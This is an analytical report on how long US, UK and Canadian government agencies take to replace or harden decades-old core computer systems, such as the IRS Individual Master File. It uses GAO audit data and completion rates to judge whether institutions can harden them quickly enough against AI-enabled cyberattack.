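# How fast governments have rebuilt their core computer systems, and what that says about hardening them against AI-enabled attack

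## Why old government systems are used to judge how fast institutions can harden

Governments use computer systems to collect taxes, pay pensions and direct air traffic, and some of these systems have been running since the 1960s. A core system is one that an agency needs to do its main job. At the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the Individual Master File holds the authoritative record of each individual taxpayer, and the agency uses it to update accounts, assess tax and generate refunds. The Social Security Administration uses a set of 162 subsystems, known as Title II, to determine who is eligible for retirement benefits and how much they receive. The Department of Veterans Affairs tracks veterans' claims on the Benefits Delivery Network. *Federal Agencies Need to Address Aging Legacy Systems*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies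 for Congress, lists these systems as about 56, 31 and 51 years old, respectively, based on ages the agencies reported.

Old government systems matter to the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) and security partly because they are hard to defend, and a successful attack on one would stop a service that millions of people need. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* warns that in the near term AI makes it easier for attackers to find and exploit weaknesses, and it lists old technology among five things that organisations should deal with at once. Governments have also spent decades trying to replace these systems, so there is a record of how long it takes a public institution to change something it depends on.

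### Why core systems last

Part of the answer is that the code has to follow changes in the law. When a legislature changes a tax rate or who qualifies for a benefit, a programmer changes the system. After forty years the code contains a great many of these changes, including special rules for people whose claims began under an older statute, and it may be the only complete record of how the agency applies them.

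Other systems also depend on the same data. A tax record may feed a benefits check in one department and a student loan calculation in another, and each connection has to keep working after any change. For example, Computer Weekly's report on a UK government review of digital services says the UK tax authority's old systems need additional software before they can share data with newer ones. Core systems also have to run every day, so a pension agency cannot close for a month while engineers move its records.

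So agencies keep paying to run the old system. US federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on information technology, about 80 percent of it on running and maintaining what they already have, according to GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025). Nobody knows how much of that goes on old systems, because agencies do not have to report it. The UK government estimated that nearly half of its £4.7 billion technology spending in 2019 went on keeping old systems running, according to *Government cyber resilience* (2025) by the National Audit Office, which audits UK government spending.

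A legacy system is an old system that is still in use and is costly or risky to maintain. Official definitions vary, which makes counts hard to compare. According to GAO, the US Department of Defense calls a system legacy when it is due to retire within three years, so a system with no retirement date does not count, however old it is. The UK's *Updated Definition of Legacy IT* (August 2026) instead bases the definition on whether continued use creates an unacceptable burden or risk, and explicitly excludes age as a criterion.

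### COBOL and the mainframe

Many of these systems contain COBOL, the Common Business-Oriented Language. *Built to Last* (Hicks, 2020) traces it to a 1959 meeting called by Mary Hawes of the computer manufacturer Burroughs. The meeting led to a committee of industry, government and military experts, who built the language from plain English words so that both managers and programmers could read a program. An instruction to compute a social security payment reads "MULTIPLY EARNINGS BY TAXRATE GIVING SOCIAL-SECUR ROUNDED." Social Security still had more than 60 million lines of COBOL in 2018, according to WHYY's *Why N.J. wants coders fluent in a 60-year-old language*.

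Most government COBOL runs on mainframes, large central computers built for high volumes of transactions. The machines are often new. One tax processing system on GAO's 2025 list was 59 years old, but its oldest hardware was one year old. Another was 51 years old and had no hardware older than six months.

People often blame the programming language when an old system fails. In spring 2020, unemployment claims overwhelmed New Jersey's system, and the governor publicly appealed for COBOL programmers. Hicks reports that later investigations traced the errors to the website where people filed claims, a newer program written in Java, while the COBOL system behind it kept processing them. Ad Hoc's *The problem might not be COBOL* (2020) agrees and adds that the state ended up hiring no COBOL programmers. Ad Hoc is a contractor that sells the kind of web work it recommends, so it stands to gain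 from this diagnosis, but Hicks, a historian, does not. Larson's WIRED column *Don't Inhale* (2026) still treats the episode as evidence against COBOL, which it likens to asbestos.

Neglect explains the failures of 2020 better than age does. The Nebraska Office of the CIO's *Legacy Attitudes* (2021) attributes them to states not maintaining their systems for years, and Hicks points to budget cuts that had eliminated maintenance staff. GAO and Hicks disagree about staffing. GAO counts COBOL as a risk because agencies struggle to find people who know it and may pay extra for them. Hicks replies that plenty of young programmers know COBOL, but offers thin evidence, the ages of a Facebook group's members. Both could be right, since programmers who know COBOL may not want to work for a government salary.

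Whether anyone still issues fixes for a system matters more for security than the age of its programming language. Four of the 11 systems on the 2025 list had hardware or software that its maker no longer supported, and two of those four used no outdated language. Both of the old tax systems ran on supported products, including COBOL.

### Replacement, repair and hardening

An imaginary county office uses a computer program from 1988 to pay a heating allowance. Every clerk uses the same password, and anyone on the office network can reach the payment screen.

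The county could replace the old program by buying a new payment system, moving the claimants' records and the clerks' work to it, and switching the old program off. Or it could repair the program, which means changing an existing system so that it keeps working or loses a known fault. For example, a programmer could give each clerk a separate password. The county could also leave the program alone, cut its machine off from the internet and the rest of the office, allow access only from two terminals in a locked room, and practise restoring the records from a backup. All of these changes are hardening, which means any change that makes a system or an institution harder to attack or quicker to recover.

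The new passwords both repair the system and harden it. Correcting an error in how the program rounds payments would also have been a repair, but it would not have improved security. A new system with a shared password and an open internet connection could leave the county less secure than before. The time needed also differs, since replacing the system might take years and setting up the new passwords some weeks, while someone could unplug the network cable the same day.

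Governments use all of these methods. The New Zealand government's *Legacy system guidance* advises agencies to remove an old system, replace it or restrict access to it. The UK guidance *Managing legacy technology* lists more options, including re-hosting, which means moving a program to new machines largely unchanged. A re-hosted program keeps its old code and any flaws in it.

Agencies cannot protect every old system by isolating it. One US agency told GAO that it has a system that cannot receive software updates, so it keeps that system disconnected from everything else, including the department's network and the internet. This works for some specialised equipment, but not for a benefits system that takes claims online and exchanges data with a dozen other offices.

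### How an agency replaces a core system

The work falls into eight steps, which overlap in practice.

1. Budget. The agency makes a business case and asks for money. UK guidance, *Commercial and supplier management approach to mitigating and preventing legacy IT*, tells departments to allow for running two systems at once and for shutting the old one down, and to consider waiting five years or more for a return. Nobody writes code.
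2. Procurement. The agency studies the market, sets out its requirements and chooses a supplier. Again there is no code to write.
3. Recovery of the old rules. Analysts find out what the old system really does, from its code, the statutes, the manuals and the staff who use it. They read a lot of code and write very little.
4. Building. Programmers write the new system, or adapt a product that the agency has bought. Most of the coding happens here.
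5. Data migration. Staff clean the old records, match each old field to a new one and rehearse the transfer. Programmers write the conversion software, but an official has to decide what to do when two records for the same person disagree.
6. Parallel run. The agency runs the old and new systems on the same inputs and compares the outputs before it relies on the new one. Programmers write comparison tools and correct the errors that turn up.
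7. Cutover. This is the moment at which live work moves from the old system to the new one. It needs some short programs and one large decision. GSA's *M3 Playbook Guidance*, from the US General Services Administration, asks agencies to have a plan ready in case they decide not to proceed, or have to go back to the old system halfway through.
8. Switching off. The agency moves the last users and connections, archives the records and shuts the old system down, with little new code.

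The same body's *M3 Playbook* divides a move to a new system into 67 activities. Judging by their titles, only three consist mainly of building software: configuring the system, developing its interfaces and developing its reports. The playbook is for agencies that buy a service. An agency that builds its own system has much more to program, but faster coding would still do little to speed up budgeting or procurement.

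Canada's federal payroll shows how much testing a parallel run, in which the old and new systems process the same work, can require. Public Services and Procurement Canada pays more than 400,000 employees through a system called Phoenix. In April 2022 it began moving Phoenix to a different database because the maker of the existing one was about to end support. The department's *Final Assurance Report Audit of Payroll Validation* describes the tests. The team ran the same payroll on both databases and required gross pay to match to within three cents on 99 percent of cheques. It planned four rounds of testing, with a fifth in reserve, but cancelled the fourth because the two databases sorted information differently, which caused large discrepancies. The fifth round ran from July to October 2024 and exposed several coding errors, though 99.99 percent of cheques met the gross pay test.

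The department switched to the new database on 22 October 2024, with no way back to the old one. The team had recommended going live with a corrected copy of the version the auditors had checked. To save time and money, the team had not produced detailed files for most of the tests on that copy, so the auditors could give no assurance about it. Management reported several successful pay periods afterwards. The project took two and a half years, and it replaced only the database under the department's pay software.

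### The argument from slow replacement

The argument that the history of these systems can test has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI raises attackers' ability quickly.
2. Governments can secure many public systems only by changing or replacing them.
3. Institutions have done this slowly.
4. So a period of exposure is likely, in which attackers can do more than many public systems can withstand.

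A May 2025 assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, supports the first premise. The centre judged that AI would almost certainly make intrusions more effective and more frequent. The time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use by attackers had already shrunk to days, and the centre expected AI to shorten it further. An agency whose supplier has stopped issuing fixes has no supplier patch to install, however quickly it can act.

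The second premise has good support, at least for the worst systems. Seven of the 11 systems on GAO's 2025 list had known vulnerabilities that agencies could not remove without modernizing the systems. Eight could not adopt zero trust, a security design in which every user, device and request is checked, even inside the agency's network. But GAO picked these 11 as the worst of 69 systems that agencies had nominated, so these proportions are weak evidence about government systems in general.

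The words "changing or replacing" are also ambiguous. If they mean only replacement, the second premise is too strong, because agencies can protect some old systems by isolating and repairing them. If they also cover changes as small as a new password rule, the second premise is easy to accept, but the third then needs evidence that governments are slow at small changes too. The best-known evidence is about replacement. By February 2025, US agencies had finished modernizing three of the ten systems that GAO had called most critical in 2019.

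The United Kingdom provides some evidence about hardening itself. In January 2022 the government set out to be "significantly hardened" against cyber attack by 2025, but in January 2025 the National Audit Office found that it had not improved fast enough. Independent reviewers had examined 58 important systems and found that departments were doing poorly on basic measures, including two that don't require a new system: keeping a list of equipment and planning the response to an attack. Departments were also short of staff and money. In 2023-24 one in three central government cyber security posts was vacant or held by a temporary worker, and in March 2024 departments had no fully funded plan to deal with 120 of their 228 known legacy systems. The government's assurance scheme left out legacy systems because many of its recommended controls would not apply to them, so the centre of government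 did not know how well departments had isolated these systems.

The NCSC comes close to this conclusion. It expected a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that do not. It said AI would help defenders too, but that there was only a remote chance that all of them would have it by 2027. If the NCSC is right, access to defensive tools matters as well as the age of the code.

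A cyberattack can do lasting harm to an institution even when it stays open. Attackers hit the British Library in October 2023, and the National Audit Office reports that the library was still rebuilding its research services and computer systems a year later.

### What to record about each case

GAO expects a modernization plan to give milestones, describe the work and explain what will happen to the old system. Comparing such a plan with the outcome shows when the project started, when it was due to finish, when it actually finished, what it covered, and whether the agency switched off the old system.

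The due date should be the first one the agency set, since an agency that resets its schedule every two years can always claim to be on time. Scope matters because "modernization" can mean either moving a program to new machines or rebuilding it from scratch, which take very different amounts of time. An agency that launches a new system while the old one keeps running has to defend both.

The Canadian database project started in April 2022, was planned to take a little over two and a half years, and finished in October 2024, roughly on time. It covered the database and development tools beneath an existing payroll system. The old database can no longer be used as a fallback, but that does not establish that the department has switched it off.

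## The US federal list of most urgent old systems, 2019 to 2025

GAO reviewed the US government's old systems in 2016, 2019 and 2025. For the 2019 review, agencies named the systems they most needed to modernize, and almost six years later GAO asked them how many they had finished. Their answers give a rough base rate, meaning how often or how fast something has happened in comparable past cases.

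GAO's 2016 review gave examples of old systems but did not list the most urgent ones. It found that 5,233 of about 7,000 federal technology investments went entirely to running existing systems, and it described seven systems that were at least 30 years old. Agencies had defined plans to update or replace four of the seven but no firm dates for the other three. One of the four was the Defense Department system that coordinates US nuclear forces, which still used 8-inch floppy disks and which the department planned to update by the end of fiscal year 2017.

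GAO also asked the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending for the president, to issue draft guidance that would make agencies identify their legacy systems and plan for them. OMB agreed but had still not issued it nearly ten years later, though doing so requires no programming. In 2018 it told agencies to manage the risks to their most valuable systems, which include only some of the old ones, and in March 2024 it told GAO that it considered the matter closed. GAO disagreed, and in July 2025 it suggested that Congress require the plans instead. Congress had not acted by February 2026, according to GAO's tracking.

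### How GAO chose the systems

GAO's *Agencies Need to Develop Modernization Plans for Critical Legacy Systems* (2019) started from lists that 24 large agencies had given congressional committees in 2017. The auditors asked each agency to confirm or update its three systems most in need of modernization. Some agencies named more or fewer than three, and the US Agency for International Development said it had no legacy systems. In total, the agencies named 65 systems.

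The auditors then scored the systems in two rounds. The first used nine attributes, including age, supplier support, programming language and the agency's own rating of security risk. The 21 highest-scoring systems went into a second round, which added the number of users, running costs, labour costs, potential savings and whether the agency had a modernization plan. The ten with the most points made up the "most critical" list.

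In 2025 the agencies named 69 systems, and GAO scored each on 16 attributes, for a maximum of 100 points. A system more than 50 years old got 10 points for age. One that the government had designated a High Value Asset, such as a system an agency needs for its primary mission, also got 10. The two new attributes both concerned security. A system that could not adopt zero trust got 5 points. A system with known vulnerabilities that only modernization could remove got 5 if the agency was reducing the risk in the meantime and 10 if it was not. Eleven systems scored between 51 and 60, and the rest scored 48 or less.

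Only 20 of the 100 points depend directly on security, through the two new attributes and the agency's rating of cybersecurity risk. Supplier support and hardware warranties account for another 15. The ranking therefore mixes security risk with age, size and expense, and a new, cheap system that attackers could easily enter might rank near the bottom.

### What agencies had finished by February 2025

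Agencies told GAO that by February 2025 they had finished modernizing 28 of the 65 systems. Work was under way on 34 and had not begun on three. Modernizing here includes both replacing systems and repairing them.

Of the ten most critical systems, agencies had finished three.

| Agency | What the system does | Age in 2019 (years) | Position in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Aircraft maintenance | 14 | Finished in fiscal year 2020 |
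| Small Business Administration | Controls access to applications | 17 | Finished in April 2023 |
| Office of Personnel Management | Supports the agency's other applications | 34 | Finished in September 2024 |
| Education | Student information | 46 | Due September 2025 |
| Transportation | Aircraft information | 35 | Due 2026 |
| Interior | Operation of dams and power plants | 18 | Due August 2027 |
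| Treasury | Taxpayer information | 51 | Due 2028 |
| Social Security Administration | Beneficiary information | 45 | At least two more years |
| Health and Human Services | Patient records | 50 | Due end of fiscal year 2035 |
| Homeland Security | Computer network | 8 to 11 | No date |

The completion rate is the share of unfinished projects that finish in a year. To estimate it, suppose that every unfinished project has the same chance of finishing in any year. The number left then shrinks by a constant proportion, as with radioactive decay:

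number left = number at the start × e^(−rt)

Here t is the time in years and r is the completion rate. GAO published the list in June 2019, so t is 5.67 years.

- For all 65 systems, r = ln(65/37) ÷ 5.67, or about 10 percent a year. Half the projects would finish within ln(2) ÷ r, about 7 years of listing.
- For the ten most critical, r = ln(10/7) ÷ 5.67, or about 6 percent a year, and half would finish within about 11 years.

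The agencies expected to go much faster. They planned to finish 17 of the remaining 37 projects within two years of February 2025, including eight by the end of September 2025. At 10 percent a year, they would finish about seven in that time.

### How far to trust the completion rate

Agencies finished five of the 28 completed projects before GAO published its list. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, had already switched off two of its three systems. Without those five, agencies finished 23 of 60 projects, which lowers the rate to about 8.5 percent and raises the median to about eight years.

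The rate may not be constant either. According to the dates agencies gave, they finished about 9 percent of the open projects a year up to the end of 2022 and about 7 percent a year after that. A slowdown would be expected if the easier projects finish first, but the later figure is based on only six completions.

With only ten systems in that group, one project can change the median a lot. It would have been under eight years if one more project had finished, and almost eighteen if one fewer had. So the gap between 6 and 10 percent does not show that the most critical systems take longer.

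These medians also don't measure how long a whole project takes, because they count from when a system was listed. The Commerce Department began replacing its financial management system around 2009, paused from 2013 to 2018, and moved its first bureau, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, to the new system in October 2023. A count that starts in 2019 misses about the first ten years of that project.

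Other projects were much shorter. GAO's 2019 review described five successes, chosen from 94 that agencies had put forward, which took roughly three to four and a half years each. The Treasury began rebuilding the program that deducts overdue debts from government payments in July 2011 and moved to the new version in November 2014. The Social Security Administration rebuilt its records of people who manage benefits for someone else between December 2011 and April 2016, and switched off the old system. Because GAO selected these projects as successes, they show what an agency can achieve rather than what usually happens.

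GAO's list, by contrast, is biased toward difficult systems, because agencies named their worst systems and GAO picked the worst of those. An ordinary old system might be quicker to modernize. But agencies may also have named some systems because they already had funded projects to modernize them, which would make the record look better than it should.

It is not always clear what an agency means by "finished". The Air Force planned to move its aircraft maintenance system to the cloud by September 2019, then convert its COBOL to a newer language as funding allowed. It reported completion in fiscal year 2020, which began that October. If it was referring only to the move, the COBOL may have remained in place. The Social Security Administration reported finishing one system in January 2025, yet that system is among the 69 that agencies named for the 2025 review. GAO began that review in January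 2024, so the agency may have named the system before the work ended.

A system can also leave the list while it is still unfinished. Only 16 of the 37 unfinished systems, or parts of them, appear among the 69. GAO asked each agency to name three systems, so a new, more urgent problem could displace an earlier one. The length of the list therefore doesn't show how many old systems the government has.

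### Dates that moved

The Interior Department's Bureau of Reclamation uses its listed system, which has 46 users, to operate certain dams and power plants remotely. The bureau began replacing it in 2018 and planned to finish in 2020. In July 2020 the old system failed and needed a full recovery. In April 2023 the department dismissed its contractor for not performing, after spending about $2 million on the contract, and found that it could not reuse the work. A new project was to start in May 2024 and finish in August 2027, seven years after the original date.

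Health and Human Services has a much larger job. Its Indian Health Service keeps patient records in a system from 1969, with more than 50 modules and copies on hundreds of separate computers. In 2019 the department expected to finish modernizing it within five years. A 2022 plan moved the completion date to 2030, and in March 2025 officials gave a date of 2035, blaming the availability of funds. They said a firm date would depend on how many tribal and urban Indian organizations took part. The department estimated the cost at $4.0 billion to $5.9 billion.

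In April 2022 the Transportation Department told GAO that it expected its new aircraft information system to go live that autumn (Walsh, 2023, testimony to Congress, *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems*). By February 2025 the department had missed that date and was forecasting 2026. That forecast and the Education Department's forecast of September 2025 were the earliest among the seven unfinished projects, according to FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 ‘critical’ legacy IT systems* (2025).

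The Defense Department has been postponing its deadlines for longer than any other agency. In March 2000 it announced that it would retire a system for managing defence contracts, first built in 1964, by October 2002. It could not reproduce the system's complex functions with the technology it had. It wrote another plan in 2015 but never funded it. In 2025 the system was on GAO's list of the 11 most urgent old systems and had neither a current plan nor a completion date.

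GAO recommends better planning, arguing that a project without a complete plan is more likely to run late, cost too much or fail. Only three of the 11 systems on the 2025 list had a complete plan.

The ten systems listed in 2019 provide little support for this argument. Only Defense and Interior had complete plans for their systems that year. Defense finished, but Interior fell seven years behind. The Office of Personnel Management still had no complete plan in May 2023, according to Walsh, but finished in September 2024. Ten cases are too few to settle the question, and a written plan may still help an agency notice that it is late.

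Agencies mention money more often in their own explanations. Seven agencies had missing or incomplete plans in 2025, and officials at five of them mentioned funding. The gaps in planning may be both a result and a cause of funding problems, since an agency cannot easily get money for work it has not described.

### The veterans' health record

GAO classes projects as finished, in progress or not begun, with no category for abandoned work. The Interior Department's project was "in progress" both before and after the department threw away most of a contractor's output and started again.

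A count of this kind can leave out a lot. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, has tried four times since 2001 to modernize its hospitals' electronic health record system. It abandoned the first three attempts over concerns about planning, high costs and slow delivery.

In 2017 the department began its fourth attempt, which was to replace the old record with a commercial product. It opened the new system at one site in October 2020 and at four more in 2022. It stopped the rollout in April 2023 because veterans and clinicians reported that the system was not meeting expectations. It added one more site in March 2024 and announced that December that it would resume the rollout at four others. GAO reported in March 2025 that satisfaction had improved over three years but that users at the first five sites were still generally dissatisfied. By April 2025 the department had fully carried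 out one of GAO's 18 recommendations.

So after four attempts, most of the work still lay ahead. The current project was then about eight years old, counting from 2017, and the whole effort had lasted about 24 years, counting from 2001. The first figure might be used to estimate how long a new system takes to build, but the second is the right measure of how long the department depends on the old one.

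### Paying for the work

In December 2017, Congress created the Technology Modernization Fund to address the shortage of money. Agencies apply to a board, which pays for projects to retire, replace or develop systems. At first they had to pay the money back. Congress began with $175 million and added $1 billion in March 2021. OMB then allowed agencies to repay only part of what they received, and gave priority to urgent security gaps and to projects that several agencies could share.

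The fund can help with a small project. The Environmental Protection Agency received $2.5 million, the whole estimated cost of modernizing its radiation monitoring system. The Department of Housing and Urban Development received $20 million for a mainframe and five COBOL applications, and the board said the department would otherwise have had to wait several years.

The Technology Modernization Fund is too small to pay for large projects. By April 2025 its board had approved just over $1 billion in total, for 69 projects at 34 agencies. The Indian Health Service project alone would cost at least four times that total. (GAO's 2025 list also has 69 entries, but this is a coincidence.)

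Savings have also been slow. In December 2023 GAO reported that 24 projects were expected to save about $756 million and had so far saved $14.8 million. Some of the gap exists because an agency saves little until it can switch off the old system. Savings are also a poor measure of a project whose purpose is security.

Budgeting for this work is also hard because overruns can be very large. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) concludes that the overruns of technology projects follow a power law. This means that the share of projects with an overrun above x is proportional to x^(−α), where α is fixed, so each doubling of x divides the share by 2^α. If α were 1.5, for illustration, then of every 100 projects that exceed their budget by at least 50 percent, about 35 would exceed it by at least 100 percent, 12 by at least 200 percent and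 four by at least 400 percent. If overruns followed a bell curve instead, the largest of these would almost never happen.

An agency that budgets for a typical overrun is therefore unprepared for the rare one that uses up the money for several other projects. The average of past overruns is also a poor guide, because one extreme case can change it greatly and a small sample may not include one.

The finding is about cost, and delays may not follow the same pattern. If they did, a project that had already run for many years would be less likely to finish in the next year than a new one, and the constant rate used above would overstate how quickly the slowest projects would finish.

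### What the 2025 list shows about security

Agencies reported that 18 of the 69 systems, about a quarter, had vulnerabilities that only modernization could remove, and that 23, a third, could not adopt zero trust. Among the worst 11 systems, the counts were seven and eight, respectively. GAO's ranking gave points for both problems, so the worst 11 were bound to have them more often than the rest.

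The oldest systems had vulnerabilities of this kind less often than the rest. Three of the 17 that were at least 40 years old had them, compared with 15 of the 51 that agencies reported as younger. None of the Treasury's four systems had any, including the two tax systems among the worst 11, and neither did the three at Social Security. This may partly reflect how agencies answer the question. Interior and Transportation reported such vulnerabilities in all seven of their systems, which are more than a third of all the systems reported to have them. Still, an agency that used age alone to decide which systems to secure would often choose the wrong ones.

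Agencies said they were reducing the risk in 15 of the 18 vulnerable systems. The other three were at the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and Transportation. Energy's system stores personal data on its employees and contractors, and the department told GAO that it applies the latest patches to the system's hardware and software. Those patches do not remove the vulnerabilities that only modernization can fix.

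Agencies can often harden an old system much faster than they can replace it. In August 2022 Interior withdrew the dam system's authorization to operate, the formal approval that a federal system needs, because of unaddressed security risks. It restored the approval conditionally in September 2023 after corrective work, and by March 2024 staff had closed six of the highest-priority items. The department also keeps the system isolated. It did all this while the replacement was slipping from 2020 to 2027. GAO has pointed out that isolation does not remove every risk, since someone can still carry in malicious software on a USB drive.

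The Environmental Protection Agency also planned to protect the radiation monitors before retiring the old system. It approved the plan in March 2023 and scheduled a firewall for the end of 2024, new workstations by September 2025, a supplier-supported product a year later, and the old system's retirement for late 2027 or 2028. If the agency keeps to this schedule, the firewall will precede the old system's retirement by at least three years.

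Homeland Security's entry on the 2019 list is a network of routers and switches at the Federal Emergency Management Agency. A September 2018 assessment found 249 vulnerabilities in it, 168 of them high or critical. The agency has told GAO that it does not intend to set a completion date. (The September 2026 date in the 2025 review is for a different Homeland Security system, which holds biometric records.) The lack of a date is not necessarily a sign of neglect, because engineers can replace a network one device at a time and the work may have no natural end. However, a count of completed projects will show no progress on this network, even if the agency fixes all 168 high or critical vulnerabilities.

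The government's 2023 cybersecurity strategy called for removing, within a decade, every legacy system that cannot adopt zero trust, or reducing the risk from those that could not be replaced in time. At a completion rate of 10 percent a year, about 37 percent of such systems would still be running after ten years, and the government would have to reduce the risk from them instead.

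## The tax master file at the US Internal Revenue Service

The Treasury's entry on GAO's 2019 list is a tax system due for completion in 2028, probably the Individual Master File. GAO does not name the system, but the National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*, a commentary by a taxpayers' lobby group, suggests the same match. The match is somewhat uncertain because the age the Treasury gave in 2019 is about eight years too low for that file. The IRS has been trying to replace the file since the 1990s.

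### What the file does

According to a privacy assessment by the IRS (2026), a series of programs called runs updates taxpayers' accounts in the file each night. The runs check incoming returns, payments and corrections, post them to the accounts and analyse the results. They then produce the data for refunds and notices, along with files for other systems.

The public cannot access the file, and most employees never work in it directly. Employees who answer taxpayers' calls use the Integrated Data Retrieval System, which takes data from the master files and sends changes back. More than 60,000 employees use that system every day.

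The assessment lists more than two dozen connections to the master file. Inside the agency, the file supplies data to the systems that look for fraudulent refunds, send notices, file liens and find unreported income. It also exchanges data with the Census Bureau, the Social Security Administration and the federal office for child support. A replacement has to support every connection on the list.

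### Why the code is hard to replace

The file's programs are written partly in COBOL, which uses English words, and partly in assembly language, which is harder to replace. Assembly code lists the machine's basic operations, such as loading a number, comparing it with another and jumping to a different instruction depending on the result. To find out why an instruction is there, a programmer may have to reconstruct a tax rule from hundreds of such steps.

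Sieger (2022), then the agency's chief information officer, described the scale of the job in *Modernizing tax processing systems*. The code contained 40 years of changes in tax law, and the accounts had to balance to the penny. The program could follow more than 6,000 logical paths, or sequences of decisions, some of which were used only once every ten years.

A parallel run may not test rarely used code paths. If a path has a 10 percent chance of being used in any year, two filing seasons of testing have a 19 percent chance of exercising it. Testers can also invent cases, but only for rules they know about.

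Sieger added that only a few experts knew the assembly code, and that they had to keep the current system up to date while they worked on its replacement.

### The attempts so far

Tax Systems Modernization, the IRS's programme of the 1990s, had cost an estimated $3 billion to $4 billion by 1997, when the agency's head of technology conceded that the new systems did not work in practice.

The IRS began work on the Customer Account Data Engine (CADE) in 2000, according to Surf Wiki's *Customer Account Data Engine*. CADE took over the simplest returns first. The agency stopped developing it in 2009 after concluding that moving the complicated returns to it would take too long.

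Its successor, CADE 2, moved taxpayer data to a modern database and set out to convert the old code to Java, a newer language that many more programmers know. Sieger dates the project's start to about 2012. By July 2022 the agency had converted more than 90 percent of the core code for individual returns, and it aimed to finish that part in fiscal year 2023.

At about the same time, the IRS suspended two projects essential to replacing the file. GAO's *Information Technology*, which reviewed the agency's plans as of August 2022, reports that officials had reassigned the staff to tasks they considered more urgent. The agency had aimed to replace the file by 2030, but GAO now described the completion date as unknown.

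The code conversion evidently continued, because the IRS began running the new software, the Individual Tax Processing Engine, alongside the old system in April 2024. Nextgov/FCW's *IRS will stick with legacy processing system for the upcoming tax season* (2024) reports that the two systems' outputs matched 99 percent of the time. If that figure refers to taxpayers, the outputs differed for about 1.6 million of the agency's 163 million. The Canadian payroll team reached 99.99 percent on gross pay before it made a much smaller change.

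The agency had hoped to switch to the new engine before the 2025 filing season. In September 2024 the commissioner, Danny Werfel, postponed the switch to summer 2025 so that the engine could first go through a whole season, including the peak. He also worried that a failed launch would pull staff away from the agency's other modernization projects.

### The finish dates

A news article from the time of these tests, reposted by the blogger paserbyp, reported that the agency's internal projections gave 2028 as an optimistic date for retiring the file. The National Taxpayers Union later gave 2030 as the completion date for CADE 2.

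| When given | Target | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 or 2022 | Replace the file | 2030 | No known date after the 2022 suspension |
| July 2022 | Finish converting the core code | Fiscal year 2023 | Tests alongside the old system began in April 2024 |
| 2024 | Switch to the new engine | Before the 2025 filing season | Postponed to summer 2025; two runs in production since mid-2025 |
| 2024 | Retire the file | 2028 at best | Not yet due |
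| February 2025 | Modernize the Treasury's listed system | 2028 | Not yet due |
| 2025 | Complete CADE 2 | 2030 | Not yet due |

The cutover slipped by at least half a year, and by more for any work the new engine has not taken over. Nobody can measure the slip in the retirement date yet, because the agency dropped its 2030 target long before that date. Even retirement in 2028 would come 28 years after work on CADE began.

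### The cuts of 2025

In early 2025 the IRS changed its priorities and stopped work on several modernization programmes, according to *Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Internal Revenue Service* (Hill, 2025). Hill was then the acting Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), who audits the agency. TIGTA's *Progress of Information Technology Modernization Efforts for Calendar Year 2024* (2025) reports that the IT department lost 450 employees in February. In March the agency put 48 senior IT employees on leave and closed the office that ran its transformation.

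Counts of the year's losses vary, probably because they cover different periods and treat people on paid leave differently. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers within the agency, found that the IT department had lost 31 percent of its staff. Hill gives 25 percent by May 2025. FedScoop's *IRS faces inventory backlog, IT project delays this filing season, watchdog says* cites a TIGTA memo in which IT staff fell 16 percent, from 8,504 in October 2024 to 7,135. In a later TIGTA count, reported in FedScoop's *IRS inventories rose in 2026 following staff cuts, programming delay*, the loss over a year was 42 percent.

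The agency's leadership and funding were also changing. GAO's *2025 Tax Filing* (2026) counts seven commissioners up to August 2025. In August 2022 Congress gave the agency $79.4 billion to spend through 2031, but later laws cut this to $25.9 billion.

The 2026 filing season went better than many had feared, although the agency did not finish the programming it needed to process paper returns until mid-February. So the agency could still run its old systems with far fewer people, at least for one season.

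The cuts also removed people who worked on AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that one research group lost 63 employees who had worked on AI full-time or part-time. The agency had 126 uses of AI in June 2025, up from ten in August 2022, but 77 of them were still in development. Officials planned to use more AI but had not worked out which skills they needed or how to fill the gaps. Treasury leaders expected AI to make up for some of the lost staff. In October 2026 the agency's chief was promoting an "AI-first IRS" (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). The agency had hired more than 4,000 people that year, but its headcount had barely changed.

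### Where the replacement stands

The new engine went into production in mid-2025, about when Werfel had said it would, but apparently for only part of the work. The IRS's *Capital Investment Plan* for fiscal year 2027 mentions two runs, J12 and J15, but does not call the engine the system of record. The privacy assessment of May 2026 still describes the old file as posting transactions every night.

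Much of the earlier processing also remains to be converted. In fiscal year 2025 the agency converted runs 6 to 11 of the stage before posting and used AI tools to improve the resulting Java. But the plan also lists runs 2 to 11 as work still to complete in 2026 and 2027, so the conversion of the later runs may be only partial. (A later section covers the use of AI to translate old code.)

The new store for taxpayer accounts is at an even earlier stage. It belongs to a follow-on project that is meant to process transactions as they arrive instead of overnight. By December 2024 the IRS had only started to develop the first part of that project, and under the investment plan, work on the account store starts in 2026 or 2027. The 90 percent reported in 2022 therefore measured progress only on the core code, which is one part of replacing the file.

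The IRS expects to spend $316 million on its tax account systems in fiscal year 2026 and $271 million in 2027, figures that include work on other systems. This spending is hard to reconcile with *IRS chief reorganizes tax agency days before filing season*, in which Bogage reported in January 2026 that the agency was dropping a plan to overhaul much of its old mainframe technology and would connect its separate data systems instead. Perhaps the agency gave up the wider overhaul but kept converting the master file. Connecting old systems can make their data easier to use, but the old programs keep running and the agency has another connection to protect.

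Hill wrote in October 2025 that the IRS still planned to retire the file, but the investment plan's section on tax accounts gives no date. Retiring it would still leave the Business Master File, which does the same job for businesses, in place. The IRS estimated that modernizing that file would cost $549 million, while an independent assessment in April 2024 estimated $1.25 billion.

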